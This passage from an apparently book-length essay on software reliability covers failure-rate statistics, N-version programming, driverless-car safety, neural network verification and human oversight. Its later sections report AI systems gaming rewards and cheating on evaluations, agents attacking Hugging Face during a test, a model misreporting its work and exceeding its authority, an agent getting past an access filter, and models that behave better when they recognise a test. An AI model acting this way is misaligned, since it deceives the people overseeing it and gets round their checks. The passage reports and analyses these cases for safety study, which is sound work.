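Hardware engineers also want systems that fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. Testing a whole system to that level would take too long, since running 10,000 copies at once only cuts the time from 342,000 years to 34. For random failures, however, engineers can test the components and calculate the system's failure rate. Suppose an aircraft needs only one of two computers, and each fails at random once in 100,000 hours on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10¹⁰. To show that one computer fails no more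 than once in 100,000 hours, engineers need 300,000 hours without failure, which a hundred copies can provide in 125 days. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption if the computers have separate power supplies and enough shielding.

Even when every copy of a system shares a design fault, hours of operation from different copies can be added together if the copies receive different inputs, because a hundred copies then cover a hundred times as many situations. But a spare copy has the same fault and doesn't make failure any rarer, so the only way to show a failure rate of one in 10⁹ hours is to observe the whole system for billions of hours.

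The largest source of such hours is the fleet in service. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, count 27,012 commercial jets worldwide. If each carried passengers for 3,000 hours a year and all ran the same unchanged program, the fleet would take 37 years to accumulate 3 × 10⁹ hours.

Littlewood and Strigini don't expect a switch to hardware to solve the problem, because design faults are just as hard to find by testing in equally complicated hardware. They acknowledge that working in hardware might discourage people from making the design so complicated.

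### Finding and fixing faults

Developers usually repair a program when a test fails, but these repairs tend to improve reliability less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini tracked the improvement in a military command and control system and projected it forwards. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

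Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour flights, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

These projections also assume that each repair works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only test of a repair is another long run.

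### Programs written by separate teams

Copies of a program share its design faults, but separately written programs might not. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Suppose three versions each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about once in 10⁸ hours, and testers need only show that each version fails no more than once in a million runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could be as high as about one in a hundred.

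In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared their results with those of another, heavily tested program.

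Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 cases in which two or more failed together. There were 1,255 such cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one student had checked whether three points lie on a line by looking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts.

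People who work separately can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input. The chance that two such programs both fail, averaged over all inputs, is

(average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

and it equals the square of the average, as independence requires, only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs never cause trouble and that each program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on the rest. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

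Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They called its task small and its student programmers' methods casual, and Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study of six flight-control programs, which had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA study had not tested for independence or published failure rates. Its 64-page specification also dictated much of the design, so the programs had less room to differ. Counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons.

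NASA had meanwhile run a larger experiment, with 20 programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. According to Knight and Leveson, the results of this experiment were also inconsistent with the programs failing independently. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the NASA team makes the general point that the success of spare copies against physical wear doesn't automatically carry over to software.

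The critics were right that short student programs are a poor model of an airliner's software, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. But the critics offered no measurements supporting the assumption that versions fail independently. Voting did reduce failures in the experiment. A single version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, while three versions voting together failed on about 4 in 100,000, an improvement of about 17 times. If the versions had failed independently, three voting together would have failed on around one in a million. Voting can therefore make a system noticeably more reliable, but it doesn't justify multiplying the versions' small failure probabilities to arrive at one in 10⁹.

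Further experiments could not justify the assumption that versions fail independently either, as Butler and Finelli explain. Suppose that each version fails once in 10,000 hours and that versions fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would estimate one system failure in about 33 million hours, which is more than 300 times too long.

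Interest in the method has revived because AI models have made extra versions cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, they may share even more misunderstandings than the students' programs did.

### Whether a program can have a failure rate

Daniels and Tudor object to the whole calculation. They say that because programs don't wear out, it makes little sense to give one a failure rate as if it were a mechanical part. In one of their two main examples, a program counts its own runs in a 16-bit number, which can't go above 65,535, so it works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. In the other, a program mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

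Littlewood answers that the uncertainty arises because people don't know which inputs will make the program fail or which inputs it will receive. A fixed fault triggered by unpredictable inputs causes failures at unpredictable times. In an email discussion, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), Tudor accepted that the environment is probably random but maintained that the software is not and therefore has no reliability. The reply was to speak of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair".

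The argument resumed after Daniels and Tudor's 2022 paper. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replied that their examples don't meet the conditions for the model they criticise, which requires the same chance of failure on every run. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini also defended the use of probability.

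The defenders are right in principle, because the mathematics doesn't require a part to wear out. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple safety lock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Their examples are still a serious practical warning, because engineers often can't tell whether the model's conditions hold. The communications system at Palmdale failed when a timer ran down, and no amount of running time on systems that staff restarted every 30 days would have revealed the fault. Running more copies doesn't help reveal such faults either. As Daniels and Tudor note, running a million copies for an hour each gives no evidence about the second hour. Similarly, a fault triggered by the date 29 February would affect every copy of a program on the same day.

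Standards also differ on this question. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing. An annex lists how much failure-free experience existing software needs at each of four levels of safety. For the highest level, in continuous use, the figure is 3 × 10⁹ hours at 95 per cent confidence, which follows from the 3/T rule. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) accept the approach but find the annex's guidance sparse and sometimes misleading. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, does not let engineers derive failure rates from the level of care taken in development. It also gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability, because the people who wrote it did not trust the results.

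Aviation relies instead on a strict development process. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to this standard failed to implement its requirements. The paper recommends formal proof, and Tudor's company sells a tool for it, but the record is still impressive. However, it covers only whether programs meet S in the notation D, S ⊢ R. It leaves out the Warsaw landing and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software did as specified and pushed the nose down because a single sensor had failed.

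### Miles without a death

Cars that drive themselves are the largest public trial of the 3/T rule, with miles in place of hours. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), began with the rate at which people died on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company needs

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

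without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years.

Even a safe fleet will probably have a death before it gets that far. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average in 275 million miles. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the company needs 435 million miles. If the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the company needs about 5 billion miles to show that they are safer at all, because the difference has to stand out from the ordinary variation in a small number of deaths. Injuries are much more frequent, so at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 per 100 million miles, fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

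Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven many times that distance, but some of its crashes have injured people. Researchers therefore have to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published such a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to the end of January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that the company must file with the US road safety regulator, and compared them with human crash rates for the same cities and types of road. Crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag and crashes with a suspected serious injury were all significantly less frequent for Waymo's cars. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes that caused injuries were 96 per cent less frequent,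 with a margin of error from 87 to 99 per cent.

Waymo's own employees made this comparison, and human crash rates are hard to estimate because many minor crashes go unreported. But the estimated human rate would have to be 25 times the true rate to entirely account for a 96 per cent reduction. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars had a lower injury rate than human drivers on those roads.

The same miles show very little about deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number over 56.7 million miles is 0.6, and the chance of no deaths is 54 per cent. By September 2025 Waymo had reported 127 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have a 25 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. The national rate is a rough benchmark, since it includes country roads and motorways.

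Waymo's record includes a death from January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The Waymo was not at fault, but statistics for human drivers also include blameless cars, so leaving the crash out would bias the comparison. The question of blame matters a great deal when there are only one or two deaths to count, though it hardly matters with hundreds of injuries.

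Fewer serious crashes are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, because the two usually have the same causes, but the count of deaths doesn't yet confirm that expectation. A rare fault that made a car ignore a particular kind of obstacle at high speed could kill several people without first causing many minor injuries.

### Updates and new cities

The 3/T rule applies to one version of a system in one environment, and a company that runs driverless cars keeps changing both. Suppose that an update adds a danger δ to the old failure rate, so that

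λ(new) = λ(old) + δ

The miles driven before the update limit only λ(old). If nothing else is known about the update, only the miles driven since then limit δ. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks covers 8 million miles with each version. Even if no one dies in those miles, they rule out only fatality rates above about 37 per 100 million miles, or 34 times the human rate. They are still informative about injuries, because human drivers would cause about six in that distance.

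Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after every change unless the developers can show that the earlier evidence still applies. Companies have grounds for carrying some of it over, because most of the program stays the same and they can replay old journeys with the new version in simulation. The value of that evidence depends on their judgement that the change is harmless, which can be wrong. The fault that delayed the first Shuttle launch came from two small changes, made a year apart, that had both seemed harmless.

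Moving a fleet to a new city changes the software's inputs rather than the program. Littlewood and Strigini write that nobody knows how to measure the difference between two environments well enough to apply a reliability figure from one to the other. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, 1 million of them in heavy rain. The overall fatality rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, but the million wet miles show only that the rate in heavy rain is below 300 per 100 million. If the company then moves to a city where a fifth of all driving is in heavy rain, the record is compatible with an overall rate of more than 60 per 100 million.

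The same problem arose when Ariane 5 used navigation software written for a rocket with a different flight path. A taxi company can at least begin with a few cars and supervise them closely. Ten cars that each drive 200 miles a day would take about five and a half years to cover the 4 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires to assess the injury rate, and nearly 400 years to cover the 275 million it requires for the death rate.

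## What changes when a system learns its task

A driverless taxi has to recognise pedestrians, but nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like. An engineer might start with an upright shape that has a head and two legs, but that excludes a man in a wheelchair and a child half hidden behind a parked car, and it includes a statue. Each correction brings more exceptions, as with Smith's refrigerator, yet almost anyone can say whether a photograph has a person in it. Engineers therefore collect photographs, pay people to label them, and have a computer search for a rule that fits the labels. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that the lack of a clear specification is the reason for using machine learning.

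### Examples in place of a specification

The rule usually takes the form of a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Suppose there are n photographs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. Write f for the network and ℓ for the penalty when its answer differs from the label. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty:

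(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This formula covers only the n photographs. A tiny colour picture, 32 pixels by 32, has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so about 10⁷³⁹⁸ such pictures are possible. Many networks can agree on a million of them and disagree on the rest. Rare cases also have little weight in the formula. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a network that misses every wheelchair user can still find 99.9 per cent of pedestrians.

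In the notation D, S ⊢ R, the examples take the place of S, but they specify the machine's behaviour only in the cases they contain. In other cases, engineers rely on a domain assumption that the streets will resemble the photographs. Testing the network on labelled photographs held out of training is useful, but it only samples the network's behaviour, and there is no complete S to verify against.

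For some tasks people can't supply the right answers either, but they can score the results, and the score then serves as the specification. A program learning a game may get points for winning, and a model learning to write software may get a reward when its code passes a set of tests.

### A requirement based on what people can see

Hu and colleagues found a way to state a checkable requirement without defining the object to be recognised. They propose that if a change to a picture doesn't affect a person's decision about it, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. They tried this on recognising cars.

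The researchers first measured how much change to a picture people tolerate. They used an existing measure of how much visual information survives to score each change from 0, for one that is invisible or improves the picture, to 1. Then they recruited about 2,000 people online, showed them pictures for a fifth of a second each, and asked whether each one contained a car. Some pictures were originals, and others had one of eight alterations, such as artificial frost, blur or a different brightness. They sorted the answers by the size of the change and looked for the score at which people began to do significantly worse. It was 0.84 for frost and only 0.48 for shifted colours.

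If t is that point, the first requirement is

accuracy on altered pictures with a change of at most t ≥ accuracy on the originals

The second requirement is that the network keep its original answer as often under larger changes as under the smallest ones. Engineers can check this consistency without knowing the right answers.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some fell only slightly short. ResNet50, a widely used network, correctly classified 99.57 per cent of the original photographs and 99.07 per cent of the frosted ones. The test was also strict. A network had to beat the requirement by a margin to pass, so one that handled altered pictures exactly as well as the originals would usually have failed. The results for small, blurry pictures are more worrying, since one network's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent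 when the contrast changed.

The requirement compares a network with itself, so a bad network can pass, much as the empty list did in the sorting example. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a network labels one picture in three correctly both before and after a change in brightness, which satisfies the first requirement. A program that always answered "no car" would satisfy the second. Engineers therefore also have to require a minimum accuracy.

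The limits also apply only to the task, the kind of picture and the alteration that people judged. A requirement for detecting pedestrians in heavy rain would need a new experiment. A requirement based on human judgments also would not cover a pedestrian whom human drivers can't see in the dark, though a taxi company may well want its cars to stop for that person.

### Pushing bounds through a network

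Hu and colleagues checked samples of altered pictures, so a failure could remain among the ones they didn't try. A proof can cover every picture within a limit, provided the limit is simple enough. The most common property is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input alters the answer. For a picture x with colour values x₁, x₂, … and a small number ε, the tool has to show for every other picture x′ that

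if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f(x′) = f(x)

It can't try all these pictures, so it works out how high and how low each neuron's output can go, one layer at a time. A neuron is a part of the calculation that multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. In the most common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero.

Take a network with one input x, which is normally 2 but may vary between 1 and 3. It has two neurons,

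h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − 2)

and an output y = h₁ − 2h₂. The network reports a pedestrian whenever y is positive. At x = 2, y is 3, so it reports one. The question is whether it does so over the whole range.

The simplest method computes each neuron's range separately. As x goes from 1 to 3, h₁ goes from 1 to 5 and h₂ from 0 to 1. The lowest output these ranges allow is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, so the method fails to prove the property. But no input produces that output, because h₁ is 1 only when x is 1 and h₂ is 1 only when x is 3.

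A better method keeps track of x. Between 1 and 3, h₂ never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, so h₂ ≤ (x − 1)/2. On the same range h₁ is simply 2x − 1. Therefore

y ≥ (2x − 1) − (x − 1) = x ≥ 1

and the network reports a pedestrian for every x in the range.

In a larger network even these bounds may be too loose, and the tool then splits the problem into cases. In this example, it could treat x below 2 and x above 2 separately. In the first case, h₂ is zero and y is at least 1. In the second, h₁ is at least 3 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at least 1. If the tool keeps splitting long enough, it gets an exact answer, but with 40 neurons to split there may be 2⁴⁰ cases, about 1.1 trillion.

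### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare such tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it combines straight-line bounds with splitting.

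Verification of small networks has improved considerably. One set of 186 problems concerns 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. When researchers first posed these problems, attempts to settle some of them took days, and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all of them, taking less than two minutes on each.

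The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters. That size slightly overstates what the tools can handle, because some of the problems for this network allow only one pixel to change. On two networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, where every pixel could change slightly, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems. Hatfield-Dodds's objection that even small AI models have billions of parameters therefore still holds for proofs about the whole network.

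Engineers can train a network to make proofs easier, but it then does its ordinary job less well. For one network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the competition's organisers give these results for changes of up to 2 on the scale of 255:

| Result on 10,000 test photographs | Share |
|---|---|
| Right on the original photograph | 83.5% |
| Right, with a proof that no such change alters the answer | 66.0% |
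| No result within 1,000 seconds | 6.6% |

For changes of up to 8, a network of the same design got only 57.2 per cent of the original photographs right, and the tool could prove robustness for 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks get well over 95 per cent of these photographs right, so at present getting the guarantee means giving up a great deal of accuracy.

The tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place. The runner-up, which was built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, had no recorded errors. There may be more errors, because a false proof can be caught only if somebody produces a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on a computer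 that rounds. The old proof of binary search similarly assumed whole numbers of unlimited size.

### What such a proof leaves out

Local robustness means that a network's answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly, even if that answer is wrong. A network that fails to detect a particular pedestrian can be proved locally robust if it also fails after every such change. Each proof also covers only small changes to one picture. A taxi's camera will never take the test pictures again, and most of the pictures it does take will lie far outside the range of every proof. Fog, or a pedestrian taking one step to the left, changes many colour values by much more than 2.

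The collision-avoidance networks are easier to specify and verify because their five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. Engineers can state in a sentence what the network should advise over a whole range of situations, and prove that it gives that advice. This is harder for networks that take photographs, which have thousands of inputs that mean nothing individually.

One set of problems in the competition is designed to get round this. Each problem combines a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead with a second network that draws the pictures from five inputs, one for the true distance and four for the surroundings. A tool can then check a requirement that people care about, that the estimated distance is close to the true one. The two best tools settled 20 of 21 such problems, and in 12 of them the estimate could go outside the permitted range. But the proofs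 cover only pictures that the second network can draw. That network has the same role as the world model in Guaranteed Safe AI, and someone has to show that it matches real roads.

### When the score replaces the task

Training by reward can also lead to specification gaming, in which a system exploits gaps in the scoring to do well without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average.

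A human programmer given an incomplete specification for sorting probably won't hand in a program that returns an empty list, but training has no such safeguard. If one attempt in 100,000 finds a loophole by chance, a million attempts will find it about ten times, and each time the reward makes the same behaviour more likely.

The problem persists ten years later. METR (2026), a nonprofit group that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model attempted more than 100 programming tasks, some taking people a few minutes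 and others a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

The answer depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model broke the rules or used a loophole:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

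A small example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent if the testers discard those five attempts. The rule for scoring cheating therefore determines whether the model is judged able to do tasks of this length half the time.

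None of the rules is quite right. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly, so counting those attempts as failures may understate its ability. Discarding them removes some of the most informative tasks, and R&D World reports that the resulting estimate could be anywhere from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication, but the company does not obviously gain from this finding.

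11.3 hours is the most relevant figure for someone who wants to use the model, because a task that the model only appeared to complete is of no use to them. But that figure may greatly underestimate what the model is capable of.

### An attack during a test and a shelved model

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills, hundreds of its AI agents made an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. That judgement depends partly on how far people can trust a model's written reasoning.

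If METR is right, the incident is the same kind of failure as the boat race, although this one harmed an outside company. The test's designers wanted to measure skill within the test. The scoring program was the only statement of that aim that affected the result, and agents that were good at breaking into computers could reach it.

OpenAI found related faults in a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before releasing it. It had planned to launch the model in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the work people had authorised without checking first.

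NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports another improvement in the same model, which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. The two results may be connected. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks discourages it from giving up, but also from stopping to ask permission, and may favour a report of success over an accurate one. This is a guess, because the reports give no rates for any of these behaviours and don't describe the training.

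The episode also counts in favour of testing, since OpenAI caught faults that the model displayed during testing and acted on them.

### Tests that a system can recognise

Some software behaves well only when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that many of its diesel cars carried a program that detected official emissions tests and kept pollution within the legal limit only during them. Engineers wrote that program deliberately, but an AI model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

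*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, measured how often models acted covertly, for example by concealing that they had broken a rule. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against such behaviour, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that this made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

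The effect on the 3/T rule is easy to work out. Suppose that a system recognises a test in a fraction w of the hours and then behaves perfectly. Only the remaining hours show how it behaves in ordinary use, so after T hours without failure the limit on the failure rate is

3 / ((1 − w)T)

If the system recognises 90% of its tests (w = 0.9), a thousand hours of testing without failure support a claim of at most one failure in 33 hours, instead of one in 333. If it recognises every test, those hours support no claim about its failure rate. Testers generally don't know w, and it may be higher for more capable models.

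### What learned systems do better

These failures should be compared with how written rules performed on the same tasks. No one has written rules that recognise cars in photographs as well as ResNet50, which was right more than 99 per cent of the time even when artificial frost was added to the images. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours, according to the estimate that counts every detected cheat as a failure.

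Learned systems may also ease the difficulty Smith described. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up much of the common sense that makes incomplete contracts workable. Someone who asks a current model to shorten a letter doesn't need to add that the letter should keep its meaning and stay in the same language. An older program would have needed a rule for each such condition, and its author would have forgotten some.

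This helps most where nearly everyone would want the same thing, and much less where people disagree or, like Dodds's clients, have not decided. In those cases a model will usually produce an answer, and the client may not notice that there was a decision to make.

A system can also work out what people want and still not do it. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in some tests, but that doesn't show that it misread the instructions. Better inference removes mistakes of interpretation, but not the mismatch between the reward and the task. Training can reduce that mismatch, as the o3 result suggests, but the gain doesn't automatically carry over to later models. A year later, a new OpenAI model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

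### Safety cases

When nobody can write a complete specification, developers can still write a safety case, which explains why they believe a system is safe enough so that others can look for errors. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies took an interest.

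A safety case for a pedestrian detector might combine tests like those of Hu and colleagues for rain and darkness, proofs about small changes, the fleet's injury record, and a separate emergency brake that works from radar. Each makes up for some weakness in the others, but they can still share an assumption. If all the photographs and miles come from one sunny city, two apparently independent pieces of evidence will both fail when the taxis move to a snowy one.

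*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies that build the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training as development. Two events in 2026 support this, because a safety case that began with release to customers would have covered neither. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test inside OpenAI. Later, another OpenAI agent got past a filter on internet access and contacted a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training its most advanced models.

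A safety case for training would have to show either that a partly trained model can't reach outside systems or that people would stop it before it did serious harm. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI has introduced monitoring software designed to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. In that time, 700 agents can do a combined 175 hours of work, so the developer would also need evidence of how much damage they could do before anyone read the warning.

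## Whether people can oversee systems they could not fully specify

When engineers can't write down everything they want from a system, they often put a person in charge of it. The people who assessed the missile warning from Thule in 1960 had no written rule about the moon, but they knew enough about the world to doubt that the Soviet Union would attack while its leader was in New York. Engineers hope that someone who knows what people want can step in like this wherever the specification is incomplete.

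For that to work, someone has to notice that something is wrong and understand it well enough to choose a remedy. They also need time to act, the authority to do so, and a control that works, which the Warsaw crew didn't have. If each of the five conditions holds nine times in ten, given that the others do, all five hold together only

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

of the time.

### What automation leaves for people to do

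In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make its problems with human operators worse. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can specify. This leaves the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, as well as the job of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. In manually run plants, operators might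 arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, since the operator then has no good basis for judging those decisions.

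She suggested that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, and that automatic systems should fail obviously. If a process can go wrong within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general problem-solving. The systems that fail least often may therefore need the most spending on training.

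Much of this is reasoning from a few studies of industrial plants. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, later used case studies from three fields to identify where the same problems persisted. Some newer evidence of fading skill comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed too.

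### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that MCAS operated when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

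On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS used only the faulty reading and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people.

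Boeing had relied on pilots to deal with an MCAS failure. Following guidance from the US aviation authority (FAA), it assumed they would readily recognise the movement and act at once. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) puts the assumed response time at three seconds, citing the Indonesian investigation, while the House Transportation Committee (2020) puts it at four. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, with "catastrophic" consequences, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

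Boeing tested how pilots would react, but its simulator reproduced only the movement of the tail. In the real failures, the faulty sensor also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These warnings pointed to different checklists. Before the first crash, the pilots' manual and training did not mention MCAS. In the notation D, S ⊢ R, the pilots' response was a domain assumption, and Boeing had checked it under much easier conditions than the pilots would face.

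A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before, with the same fault, and landed safely. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit noticed that they were diving. The captain turned off the tail's electric motor with two cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off for the rest of the flight. Human oversight worked as designers hope it will, even though the pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts but not his use of the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn of the remedy from his report.

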